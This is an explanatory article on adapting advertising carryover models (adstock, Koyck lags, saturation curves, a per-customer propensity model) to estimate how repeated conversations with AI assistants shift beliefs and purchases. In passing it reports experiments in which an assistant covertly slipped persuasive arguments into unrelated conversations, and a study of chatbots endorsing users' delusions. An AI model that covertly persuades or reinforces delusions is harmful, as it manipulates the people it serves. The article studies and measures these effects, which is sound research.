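# Measuring the cumulative persuasive influence of AI assistants with advertising carryover models

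## What cumulative influence means and why single conversations do not measure it

Cumulative influence is the combined effect of many exposures over weeks or months on what a person believes, buys or does. Advertising researchers have long estimated it with carryover models. Carryover is the part of an exposure's effect that is still present in later periods. The simplest of these models, adstock, is a running total of past advertising in which older advertising counts for less. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) describes it as a measure of how present the ads are in consumers' minds in a given week. In later models, each customer has an unobserved readiness to buy that rises with each contact and fades over time.

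AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise the same problem because people come back to them. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users become more active over time. An assistant might recommend the same brand of running shoe in March and again in May, or give the same reasons for the same tax policy to someone who keeps asking about the news. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or post for a user, can have a similar effect one item at a time. A "touch" is one exposure that could influence a person, whether an advertisement, a recommended item or a conversation in which an assistant argues for or recommends something.

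### One conversation, two ratings

Most experiments on AI persuasion expose each participant to persuasion only once. In a typical example by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, held one text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study, uses the same sequence, with conversations of two to ten turns.

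Researchers have also used the format to measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving money to charity. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) counted how often people chose a sponsored product after a chatbot had promoted it. The petition and donation experiments found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so a shift in someone's ratings may be a poor predictor of what that person will do.

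Such designs take little account of time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared language models with human persuaders. It coded each study's model, subject, message length and outcome measure, among other features, but not how many times participants received the message or how long afterwards researchers measured the outcome.

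### How to read the results

These studies are randomised experiments, which assign participants to treatments by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, even in ways nobody recorded, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the treatment. The control group does not receive the treatment and shows what would have happened without it. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject, so that the comparison would exclude any effect of chatting itself on people's answers.

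Researchers report persuasive effects mainly in percentage points or standard deviations. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the treatment group back a proposal, the effect is 10 percentage points. They also use percentage points for movement along a 0–100 rating scale. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it makes effects comparable across questions with different scales. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one result in both units. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. The effect was 21 percentage points when the researchers recast one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote.

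The 95% confidence interval around the 0.36 estimate ran from 0.305 to 0.412. If many teams repeated the experiment and calculated this interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with there being no effect.

In an experiment outside a survey, the intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between everyone assigned to the treatment and the control group, whether or not the people in the treatment group encountered the argument. Suppose that 1,000 people receive an assistant that argues for electric cars whenever cars come up, and that only 300 of them ever mention cars. If those 300 each move by 10 points and nobody else moves, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. Researchers accept this dilution because comparing only the 300 with the whole control group would be more misleading.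 People who bring up cars may already be shopping for one, so that comparison would attribute to the assistant purchases they were already leaning towards. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, four in ten people in the treatment group never encountered the argument.

### Four questions inside one word

"Influence" can refer to any of four quantities, and a study that measures one of them may say nothing about the rest.

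Single-conversation experiments directly measure how much one exposure persuades a person, at least among people who finish the conversation. This effect is called sensitivity in carryover models.

Measuring how long the shift lasts requires a second survey, and a few teams have run one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained after a median of ten months. Most follow-ups are shorter or smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) bases its follow-up results on 47 people who returned after about two weeks, and it ends with a call for studies over months or years of AI exposure.

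Measuring a single conversation cannot show whether the shifts from repeated conversations add up. A second conversation may give a person new reasons and shift their view further. It may also repeat reasons they have already weighed, restoring the first shift without adding to it, or it may annoy them.

Measuring how often people have potentially persuasive conversations with an assistant in ordinary use requires usage records, because persuasion experiments fix the frequency by design. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At the 0.01% rate, someone who had ten conversations a day would ask for a voting recommendation about once every two years and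 nine months.

Averages of this kind hide surges in political conversation. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where many voters have little other information. A political conversation does not always count as a touch, however. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of conversations from April and May 2026, found that only 3% of the political ones ended in advice or a recommendation. The rest mostly produced explanations and summaries, which can also sway a reader, though less openly. These figures cover only politics, so shopping and health would need separate counts.

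### Six weeks with the same first conversation

Nadia, an invented user, drives an old petrol car and rates the statement "my next car should be electric" at 40 out of 100. She asks her assistant about cars, it argues for an electric one, and her rating rises to 50. The table shows five versions of Nadia. In all five, the first conversation raises her rating by the same ten points, so an experimenter who surveyed her just before and just after it would record the same result for every version.

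The versions differ in how many such conversations she has, whether later conversations add to the remaining effect of earlier ones, and the retention rate, which is the share of the accumulated effect that remains from one week to the next. Each conversation takes place at the start of a week, and the last survey is at the end of week six.

| Conversations | Weekly retention rate | Do the shifts add up? | Points above 40 after six weeks |
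|---|---|---|---|
| Six, one a week | 0.8 | Yes | 29.5 |
| Six, one a week | 0.8 | No, each returns her to 50 | 8.0 |
| One, in week one | 0.8 | Only one shift | 2.6 |
| Six, one a week | 0.2 | Yes | 2.5 |
| One, in week one | 0.2 | Only one shift | 0.0 |

In the top row, the sixth conversation still contributes 8 points at the final survey, the fifth 6.4, the fourth 5.1, and so on back to 2.6 for the first, for a total of 29.5. This calculation is crude, since a real rating cannot keep rising by ten points a week, but it shows that the same ten-point change, measured before and after a single conversation, can lead to a changed mind or to no lasting change.

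In the third and fourth rows, Nadia ends up in almost exactly the same place whether she hears the case once and half remembers it or hears it weekly and forgets it. You could not tell these situations apart from one survey at the end of the six weeks. But if she then had a conversation every week, and the shifts added up, she would climb towards 80 in the first situation and stay at about 42 or 43 in the second. Telling them apart takes several measurements of the same person and a record of when each touch happened.

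### Reasons to expect more, and reasons to expect less

Single-conversation studies may understate how much an assistant influences people over months. Velez and colleagues point out that participants in a survey experiment talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas people know their everyday assistant, may trust it more for that reason, and can talk with it about the same subject for weeks. The assistant may also use earlier conversations to tailor its answers to the user.

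Of these, repetition has the stronger evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how warm and friendship-seeking the model was. After the month, people with the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. Among 1,506 other people who had only one session, no clear difference of this kind appeared a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the contrast is only suggestive. The evidence for memory is weaker. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 participants seek advice from a model daily for five days, with or without personalisation, and several of the changes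 came mainly from repeated exposure. However, neither experiment tried to persuade people to support a policy or buy a product, and five days is little time for a model to gather information about a user.

Single-conversation experiments may also overstate influence, because their participants are paid to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that the best evidence comes from people paid to talk to a chatbot, and argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their conditions, 14 minutes of sustained text conversation, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People also rarely raise politics with a chatbot. Those who do are probably the most engaged, as Velez and colleagues note, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment,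 eight weeks of stealth persuasion, in which the assistant slipped arguments into conversations about other things, moved attitudes about a tenth as far as one overt conversation.

A first session can also overstate a lasting effect. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

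The doubts about paid attention and rare topics concern how strong touches are outside the laboratory and how often they occur, while those about repetition and memory concern whether touches build on one another. The resulting errors may not cancel out. Rarity also matters differently for one person than for a country. Half a percent of a very large number of conversations still reaches many voters, even if few of them encounter the topic twice.

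### Borrowing the advertisers' models

Carryover models suit this problem because they represent the four quantities separately. Sensitivity represents the strength of one touch, and the retention rate represents how much of its effect persists. Another rule determines how successive touches combine, and the record of touches provides their frequency. Applying these models to assistants is a proposed adaptation, and it raises two difficulties that survey experiments mostly avoid.

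Nobody can directly observe Nadia's readiness to buy an electric car. Researchers have to infer it from what she says and does over time, such as her ratings, her questions and perhaps eventually a purchase. Statisticians call a quantity inferred this way a latent state. The latent state to be modelled here is her propensity, which determines how likely she is to accept a given product, belief or action.

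The other difficulty is confounding. Suppose Nadia's old car begins to fail, so she asks her assistant about electric cars ten times in a month and then buys one. The log shows ten touches before a purchase, but the failing car led to both the questions and the purchase. Such a common cause of exposure and outcome makes the exposure look more or less effective than it is. Random assignment removes this problem, but exposure in a log of ordinary use is not randomly assigned.

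No published study appears to fit a carryover model to the effects of assistant conversations over days or weeks. The nearest attempt covers a much shorter timescale. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted latent states of influence that rise with each endorsing message and decay turn by turn. They reset those states to zero at the start of every conversation, so the fit cannot measure how much one conversation still affects the user days later. The study was also observational, since provoking delusions on purpose would be unethical. If something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, affected both the user and the conversation in the same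 direction, the estimate of the chatbot's influence could include that effect.

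## How adstock turns a history of exposures into one number

Geometric adstock loses a fixed proportion of itself each period and then gains whatever new touches arrive. Let x(t) be the number of touches in week t, A(t) the adstock in that week, and φ the retention rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The rule is:

A(t) = x(t) + φA(t−1)

Last week's adstock followed the same rule, so you can replace A(t−1) with x(t−1) + φA(t−2), do the same to A(t−2), and carry on back to the first touch. That leaves a weighted sum of past touches:

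A(t) = x(t) + φx(t−1) + φ²x(t−2) + φ³x(t−3) + …

The *adstocks* page in the reference manual for Robyn, Meta's modelling package, gives the example of €100 of television advertising with a daily retention rate of 0.7. The advertising is worth €70 on the second day and €49 on the third.

Suppose φ is 0.7 per week, and a person has one touch in each of the first three weeks and none afterwards.

| Week | New touches | Carried over | Adstock |
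|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.19 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

To get from adstock to an outcome y(t), such as sales or a rating, multiply by the sensitivity β and add a baseline μ and an error ε(t), which stands for everything else that moves the outcome that week:

y(t) = μ + βA(t) + ε(t)

Nadia's baseline was 40, and each conversation moved her by 10 points. With this history, the model's estimate for her is 61.9 in week 3 and falls to 47.5 by week 6.

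The half-life of an exposure is the time h it takes for its contribution to adstock to fall by half. With a weekly retention rate φ, this is when φ^h = 0.5, so h = ln 0.5 / ln φ. The half-life is 1.9 weeks for a retention rate of 0.7, 6.6 weeks for 0.9 and 13.5 weeks for 0.95. A small error in a high retention rate therefore produces a large error in the estimate of how long influence lasts.

Under constant exposure, adstock climbs until each week's new touches replace what fades. At that point A = x + φA, so A = x/(1−φ). With one touch a week and φ = 0.7, adstock levels off at 3.33. Starting from zero, it reaches 88% of that level after six weeks.

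Summed over all weeks, a single exposure contributes 1 + φ + φ² + …, or 1/(1−φ). The first week accounts for 1 of that and later weeks for φ/(1−φ), so the share that falls after the first week is φ. If φ is 0.7, a study that measures only the week of the conversation captures 30% of the total. This total is a natural measure for sales, where it is the number of extra purchases, but less so for beliefs, because a ten-point shift that lasts one week counts the same as a one-point shift that lasts ten weeks.

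### Three origins of the same arithmetic

The weighted sum came from economics. Economists already used distributed lags, in which a cause spreads its effect over several periods, when the Dutch economist Leendert Koyck published *Distributed Lags and Investment Analysis* in 1954. In *Estimation of Distributed Lags*, Dhrymes, Klein and Steiglitz (1970) traced their contemporaries' intense interest in the subject to Koyck's work.

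In 1962 Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow interpreted the sum by treating advertising as an investment in goodwill. *Linear models and advertising* explains that they saw goodwill as a stock of productive capital that depreciates in proportion to its size unless the firm keeps spending to sustain it. In continuous time, the stock A changes at the rate u − ρA, where u is advertising spending and ρ is the depreciation rate. After one week without advertising, a share φ = e^(−ρ) of the stock remains.

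According to the trade publication PPC Land, Simon Broadbent of the advertising agency Leo Burnett in London later coined the word "adstock" in a 1979 paper, "One Way TV Advertisements Work". Analysts compute it from a record of spending or exposure and a chosen φ, without measuring anyone's mental state.

### The Koyck transformation and its awkward error term

Before cheap computing, an endless sum of past touches was hard to fit. Koyck's solution was to make the sum disappear. Write the model out in full:

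y(t) = μ + β[x(t) + φx(t−1) + φ²x(t−2) + …] + ε(t)

Write the same equation for the week before and multiply it by φ:

φy(t−1) = φμ + β[φx(t−1) + φ²x(t−2) + …] + φε(t−1)

Subtract the second from the first. Every past touch cancels, which leaves:

y(t) = (1−φ)μ + βx(t) + φy(t−1) + ε(t) − φε(t−1)

This week's sales now depend only on this week's advertising, last week's sales and an error. This equation looks like an ordinary regression with two predictors, and the coefficient on last week's sales looks like an easy estimate of φ.

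Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, requires predictors that are unrelated to the error. Here the error contains −φε(t−1), and ε(t−1) is also part of the predictor y(t−1). Suppose a heatwave lifts sales of a cold drink in week 5 and then passes. Advertising did not cause the extra sales, and none of them carry over into week 6. The last term in the equation removes their effect from the carryover predicted for week 6. A regression that ignores this term underestimates φ, because the drops from high to ordinary sales make carryover look weaker than it is.

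Franses and van Oest (2004), in *On the econometrics of the Koyck model*, measured the bias of least squares in simulations. With a true retention rate of 0.5, the average estimate was 0.41 from 50 observations and 0.42 from 5,000, so more data did not remove the bias. They also analysed monthly sales of Lydia Pinkham's herbal medicine, a data set marketing researchers have used for decades. Least squares put the retention rate φ at 0.37. Maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed sales most probable and here keeps φ the same in both places where it occurs, put it at 0.70. The first estimate implies that 90% of an advertisement's effect is over in 1.3 months, and the second implies that this takes 5.5 months.

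Pollock's *The Geometric Lag Scheme* describes a simpler remedy that skips the transformation. The analyst computes the adstock for a range of φ values, regresses the outcome on each version, and keeps the φ with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Many researchers instead keep last period's outcome as a predictor and assume that errors are uncorrelated from one period to the next. Least squares then gives accurate estimates in large samples, but only if everything else that affects the outcome fades at the same rate as advertising. If the rates differ, Pollock notes, the estimated rate falls between them. A researcher who regressed Nadia's rating on her rating the week before would be assuming that the effects of a passing mood and a remembered argument fade equally fast.

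Franses and van Oest point out a further difficulty, which matters when effects are small. If β is zero, φ drops out of the model because there is no effect to decay. The usual test statistic for β then no longer follows its standard distribution. A weak effect also makes φ hard to estimate, because the data contain little information about it.

Estimates of the retention rate can be poor even under favourable conditions. Ravid (2025), in *"Bayesian Marketing Mix Modeling" for Lemonade*, simulated two and a half years of weekly data for two advertising channels with retention rates of 0.4 and 0.2. The fitted model gave 0.29 and 0.32, which put the channels in the wrong order.

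So it is unsurprising that estimates for real advertising differ. PPC Land cites a 2008 working paper in which academic studies suggested half-lives of about seven to twelve weeks and industry practice suggested two to five. These correspond to weekly retention rates of 0.91 to 0.94 and 0.71 to 0.87, respectively. Meta's *Key Features*, the main guide to Robyn, gives anecdotal rules of thumb of 0.3 to 0.8 for television and 0 to 0.3 for digital advertising.

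### Other weights

Robyn and Google's Meridian are free packages for marketing mix modelling, which estimates how much each kind of advertising contributes to sales. Both start from adstock and let the analyst change the weights.

*Bayesian Methods for Media Mix Modeling with Carryover and Shape Effects* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a Google paper on which Meridian builds, divides adstock by the sum of its weights, which changes only the scale. Adstock becomes a weighted average of recent exposure, and with one exposure a week it approaches 1, whatever the retention rate. If the window is long, the values 1, 1.70 and 2.19 in the worked example become 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. β now measures the rise a person would approach with one conversation every week, so Nadia's β changes from 10 points per conversation to 33.3 points. Comparing β across studies requires knowing which version each one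 used.

Meridian also cuts the sum off at a maximum lag. Google's *Set the max_lag parameter* recommends two to ten periods for geometric weights, because the data often contain too little information to estimate effects over longer windows. If influence fades slowly, the cutoff omits a large share of it. With φ = 0.9 and a maximum lag of eight weeks, the model leaves out 39% of a touch's total effect.

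Other variants change the shape of the weights. Geometric weights are largest in the week of the touch, which suits a chocolate bar better than a car, Meta's example of a product that people rarely buy straight after an advertisement. Nadia might accept the case for an electric car in March and act on it only when her old car fails its inspection. Solow (1960), in *On a Family of Lag Distributions*, generalised Koyck's method to Pascal weights, which include the geometric case and can rise before they fall. Jin and colleagues use weights of φ raised to the power (l−θ)², where l is the number of weeks since the touch and θ is the week of the peak.

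The names of the software options are easy to confuse. Robyn offers two sets of weights based on the Weibull distribution. Only the set that uses the probability density can peak after the first period. The set that uses the cumulative distribution always starts at its maximum, though its rate of decay can change over time. Meridian's binomial weights cannot peak later either, even though their name resembles "negative binomial", another name for Solow's Pascal weights, which can. Google's *Set the adstock_decay_spec parameter* shows that the binomial weights fall from the first period and reach zero just past the maximum lag. They are meant to decay more slowly than geometric weights. With a maximum lag of eight weeks and a decay parameter of 0.5, a four-week-old exposure keeps 56% of its initial weight under the binomial curve and 6% under the geometric one.

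### Saturation, and why the order matters

Plain adstock has no ceiling. With a retention rate of 0.9, weekly conversations would eventually put Nadia 100 points above her baseline of 40, on a scale that ends at 100. Saturation curves fix this by making each further unit of exposure add less. The usual choice is the Hill function, which pharmacologists used first:

Hill(x) = 1 / (1 + (x/K)^(−S))

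K is the exposure at which the effect reaches half its maximum, and S sets the shape. If S is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start. If S is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, so the effect is small at low exposure, then rises faster, then levels off. Logistic curves are used in a similar way.

Different parameter values can give almost the same Hill curve. Jin and colleagues show two curves, one with K = 0.5, S = 1 and a maximum effect of 0.3, the other with K = 0.95, S = 0.748 and a maximum of 0.39. They nearly coincide for exposures up to 1 and separate only beyond that, so a company whose exposures never exceeded 1 could not tell which maximum was right. Jin and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. They warn that when the data are weak, the result may reflect little more than those assumptions.

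An analyst must also decide whether to apply the curve before or after adding up past touches. The table uses the simplest Hill curve, x/(1+x), where K and S both equal 1, and a retention rate of 0.7. It compares three touches in one week with one touch in each of three weeks. Each figure is the total effect over all weeks, as a multiple of the maximum weekly effect.

| Order | Three touches in week 1 | One in each of weeks 1 to 3 |
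|---|---|---|
| Saturation, then adstock | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Adstock, then saturation | 4.27 | 4.73 |

With saturation first, spacing the touches out doubles their effect. With adstock first, it adds about 11%.

Jin and colleagues prefer to apply adstock before the saturation curve when spending in any one period is small compared with the accumulated total, and suggest the reverse order when spending comes in isolated bursts. Robyn applies adstock first. Meridian does the same by default but has a setting that reverses the order, as Google's *Media saturation and lagging* explains.

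When the exposures are conversations, applying saturation before adstock assumes that a person can take in only so much in one week and starts afresh the next. Applying adstock first assumes that someone largely persuaded by earlier conversations has little further to move, however long ago those conversations took place. Both assumptions seem plausible, but they lead to quite different results for an assistant that raises a subject a little every week.

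### What the model takes for granted

To interpret β as the effect of a touch, an analyst has to assume that touches are unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these models typically infer causation from correlation. Companies violate the assumption when they advertise more because they expect demand to rise, and Nadia violated it when her failing car prompted her questions.

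Plain adstock also assumes that effects add. A fifth conversation contributes as much as the first, and two channels together contribute the sum of what each would have contributed alone. With a saturation curve, the fifth conversation can contribute a different amount from the first, but the effects of separate channels still add. Jin and colleagues assume no synergy between channels for simplicity and concede that this may be false.

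The remaining assumptions are that one retention rate applies throughout, that everyone responds alike, and that market totals are enough to work with. The data for these models are most often national and weekly, so two years give about a hundred rows. The total is the same whether everyone moved by one point or only a tenth of the people moved by ten.

Averaging over people who forget at different rates also distorts the estimated decay. Suppose half of a population retains 90% of an effect each week and the other half retains 30%. The average after one week is 60%, and a φ of 0.6 would leave 8% after five weeks. In fact 30% remains, nearly all of it among the people who forget slowly. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that forgetting slows over time, even though each person's rate is constant. Models that give each person a hidden propensity avoid this particular mistake.

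### Saturation or a change in effectiveness?

Suppose the assistant argues for an electric car once in week 1, twice in week 2, three times in week 3 and four times in week 4, and Nadia's rating is 10, 13.3, 15 and 16 points above her baseline in those weeks. Ignoring carryover, two models fit these ratings perfectly. In the saturation model, x conversations in a week raise her rating by 20x/(1+x) points. In the changing-slope model, the effect is linear within each week, but each conversation is worth 10 points in week 1, then 6.7, 5 and 4, perhaps because news about charging problems has made the arguments less convincing. If week 5 brings only one conversation, the saturation model predicts a rating 10 points above baseline, while the changing-slope model predicts 4 or less.

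*Your MMM is Broken* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2024; MMM stands for marketing mix model) shows that the problem is general. If x(t) is exposure in week t, a linear effect with a slope that varies over time is β(t)x(t). When the slope is a function of exposure, β(t) = h(x(t)), the effect equals h(x(t))x(t), which is a fixed curve in x. This happens whenever exposure only rises, because each level then occurs once, with one slope. It also happens when a third factor, such as the season, drives both spending and effectiveness. Conversely, a slowly drifting slope can reproduce a fixed curve as long as exposure changes gradually. Adstock makes that condition easier to meet because it smooths exposure.

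A simulation study measured how often this confusion arises across 2,187 settings, with 100 data sets each. A data set counted as confused if the wrong model predicted ten held-out periods at least as well as the right one. With no carryover, more than a quarter of the data sets were confused in 27% to 46% of settings, depending on the true model. With a retention rate of 0.8, the range was 30% to 47%, so carryover made confusion only slightly more common. Noise in the outcome had a much larger effect, and individual ratings and choices are likely to be noisy.

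The same ambiguity appeared in the Lydia Pinkham data and in recent data for four large brands, where the two models' prediction errors were too close to tell the models apart. Yet for a coffee brand, the recommended share of one week's budget for local television spots was 35% under the saturation model and zero under the changing-slope model. Dew and colleagues estimated that choosing the wrong model would lose the company $227,000 in revenue over 14 weeks if the saturation model was correct, and $61,000 if it was not.

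They propose that the advertiser deliberately alternate between high and low spending from one period to the next, so that spending repeatedly returns to the same levels. If a fixed curve is right, the response should also return to the same levels. In their simulations, a few periods of this were enough to tell the models apart. Strong carryover makes the test less effective, however, because adstock stays fairly level while spending alternates. With weekly touches alternating between 0 and 4 and φ at 0.9, adstock would eventually alternate between about 19 and 21. A researcher who varied how often an assistant raised a subject would have the same problem if the effects of conversations lasted for months, and would need longer gaps between the high and low phases.

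## Models that follow one person's propensity

Analysts usually compute adstock from market totals, such as a country's weekly sales. A company that records each customer's emails, calls and purchases can instead try to estimate how ready each customer is to buy on each day. That readiness is a latent, or hidden, state. In a state-space model, a hidden state changes over time and the observations depend on it.

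*DPM* (Park, Khanna and colleagues, 2015) presents the Dynamic Propensity Model for direct marketing, meaning the emails, letters and phone calls that a company aims at particular people. The model takes a dated list of one person's contacts from the company and returns a daily probability that the person will buy. In principle, it could take a dated list of Nadia's conversations with the assistant instead and estimate the daily probability that she will buy the electric car.

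### Three equations

For one customer and one product, the model is:

Propagated propensity: x(t) = s(t) + ε(t)

Predicted propensity: s(t+1) = c + φx(t) + αr(t) + βm(t)

Probability of purchase tomorrow: Pr(y(t+1) = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t+1)))

Here s(t) is the propensity the model predicts for day t from everything up to the day before. The random shock ε(t) covers anything else that changed the customer's readiness that day. Adding it to s(t) gives x(t), the propensity that carries forward. Park and colleagues draw the shocks from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The retention rate φ, which they call a damping factor, applies from one day to the next, and the constant c helps set the baseline.

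The term m(t) covers touches that the company can aim at a named customer, such as emails, letters and phone calls. The term r(t) covers display ads and referrals, and the company has only partial control over who encounters them. The data contain three kinds of touch for each term, so α and β are each a list of three sensitivities, one per kind. The outcome y(t+1) is 1 if the customer buys the product the next day and 0 otherwise.

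Propensity can be any number, and the last equation turns it into a probability. A propensity of 0 means a 50% chance of buying, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Without shocks, s settles at a baseline of c/(1−φ), and touches add their adstock times their sensitivity. The model is therefore adstock inside a logistic curve, with shocks that let two customers with identical touches differ.

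Park and colleagues added s after first trying a version with a single state, in which tomorrow's purchase depended directly on tomorrow's x and the parameter estimates did not converge. Their method alternates between estimating each customer's hidden path and adjusting the parameters to fit that path. In the single-state version, the parameters only connect one day's propensity to the next, so once the path is fixed, they are fitted to the estimated path alone and the purchases have no further effect. With s in between, the parameters also help turn today's x into tomorrow's probability of purchase, so every adjustment uses the actual purchases.

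The extra state also fixes the order of events within a day. Daily records do not show whether an email came before or after a purchase, so the model assumes that people buy at the start of the day. It therefore gives an email no credit for a purchase that the email leads to on the same day.

### What one touch does

Suppose a customer's baseline purchase probability is 0.04% a day, a propensity of −7.82. Let φ be 0.53 per day, set the shocks to zero, and give one touch an invented sensitivity of β = 1.

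| Days after the touch | Added propensity | Probability of buying that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.04% |

The touch nearly triples the probability of a purchase the next day, but over all days it adds only about 0.12 percentage points, so the company would have to contact about 800 such customers to gain one purchase.

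A second touch the day after the first raises that day's probability from 0.07% to 0.18%. This is a larger increase than the first touch produced, because propensities add and odds therefore multiply. For a customer who starts at 50%, the first touch adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 19. So in this model, the second touch has a larger effect than the first on people who are unlikely to buy, and a smaller effect on people who are undecided. This pattern comes from the logistic curve, so the model would produce it whatever the data were.

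### Fitting the hidden paths

Calculating the probability of the recorded purchases under given parameter values requires averaging over every path that each customer's hidden propensity could have followed. Because purchases are yes-or-no events, Park and colleagues do this with particle methods rather than the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method that would give an exact answer if purchases were normally distributed quantities. The computer simulates many candidate values of a customer's propensity, called particles, and moves each one forward a day at a time. It gives more weight to the particles that fit what the customer did, copies those with more weight and drops many of the others.

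Doing this for everyone at every step would require storing thousands of particles for each customer on each day. Park and colleagues avoid this by using stochastic gradient steps. The algorithm picks one customer at random, finds that customer's most probable path under the current parameters, and adjusts the shared parameters slightly to make the path and the purchases more probable. It then repeats this with another customer. The estimates had almost stabilised after about 2,000 customers, but the method can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, so it is advisable to try several starting points.

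This shortcut treats the most probable path as if it were known. Each new customer adds another path to estimate, so the resulting errors in the shared parameters may not shrink as the data grow.

### Six months of an insurer's records

Park and colleagues analysed first purchases of two financial products, using data from July to December 2012 from one of the largest insurance companies in the United States. The data covered about 70,000 customers for Product A and 20,000 for Product B. Purchases were rare, at 0.01% of customers a day for A and 0.04% for B. Over six months, the rate for B adds up to roughly 7%. They fitted the model to half the customers and tested it on the other half.

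The estimated retention rate was 0.36 per day for Product A and 0.53 for Product B, which gives half-lives of 0.7 and 1.1 days. After a week, less than 0.1% of a touch's effect on propensity would remain for A and about 1% for B.

All the touch coefficients in Park and colleagues' model were positive. Plain logistic regression, which predicts tomorrow's purchase from today's touches with no hidden state, gave negative coefficients to two of the three kinds of targeted contact for each product. Park and colleagues suggest that this happened because the company was contacting people who were less likely than average to buy, not because the contact put them off, and that their model corrects for this by tracking each customer's history.

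The model also predicted purchases by the held-out customers better than three logistic regressions, which used touches from one, two or three days. Park and colleagues plotted the share of purchases each model caught against its false-alarm rate, and theirs had the largest area under the curve. The models were about equal at very low false-alarm rates, which matter to a company that can afford to contact only its few best prospects.

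### Do positive coefficients mean that touches work?

The negative coefficients that prompted this explanation are weak evidence of a real effect. For Product B they were −0.60 and −0.33, with p-values of 0.19 and 0.31, meaning that if the true effects were zero, estimates at least this far from zero would occur 19% and 31% of the time. The negative estimates may be due to chance, in which case no hidden state is needed to explain them.

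A positive coefficient also does not show that a touch caused purchases. The company chose whom to contact, and the model does not explain how it chose. The likelihood has a separate term for the marketing strategy, and that term does not depend on the customer's propensity. If the company wrote to people who were already about to buy, the model would attribute some of those purchases to the letters.

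Customers also initiated some of the "touches" themselves. The three semi-targetable kinds included clicks on display ads, and in the plain regression for Product B, each kind was associated with 7 to 24 times higher odds of buying the next day. Someone who clicks on an insurance ad is probably already shopping for insurance, just as Nadia asked about electric cars because her car was failing. Park and colleagues suggest adding life events, such as a marriage or a new baby, to the equation for predicted propensity, which would help when the company knows about them. They also say that randomised experiments should confirm the model's predictive performance.

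The same clicks cast doubt on the short half-lives. The model uses one φ for all six kinds of touch, and if people tend to click during a day or two of shopping and then buy, φ will partly measure how long shopping lasts. Park and colleagues support exponential decay with histograms of the time between a buyer's last touch and the purchase. But if a company sent letters on random days and they had no effect, the time since the last letter would still look exponential. Park and colleagues would need to compare the histograms with data from people who did not buy.

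A single φ does not fit the paper's own regression on three days of contacts well. For one kind of targeted contact with Product B, the coefficients from the newest day to the oldest were 1.25, 1.11 and 1.71. With a φ of 0.53, they would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.66 and then 0.35. This kind of contact may take a few days to work, which the model cannot represent.

### How much the hidden state adds

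A latent state is useful when observations keep correcting it, but here they hardly do. Almost nobody buys on any given day, so a day without a purchase is very weak evidence about a customer's propensity, and the estimated path for a non-buyer follows the touches almost exactly. Even a purchase changes the estimate little. With φ at 0.53 and shocks of variance 1, the most probable path for a buyer reaches only about 0.39 above what touches alone would predict, enough to raise a daily probability of 0.04% to 0.06%. The model may therefore predict better mostly because it takes older touches into account. A logistic regression on adstock would have been a fairer baseline than one that ignores everything more than three days old.

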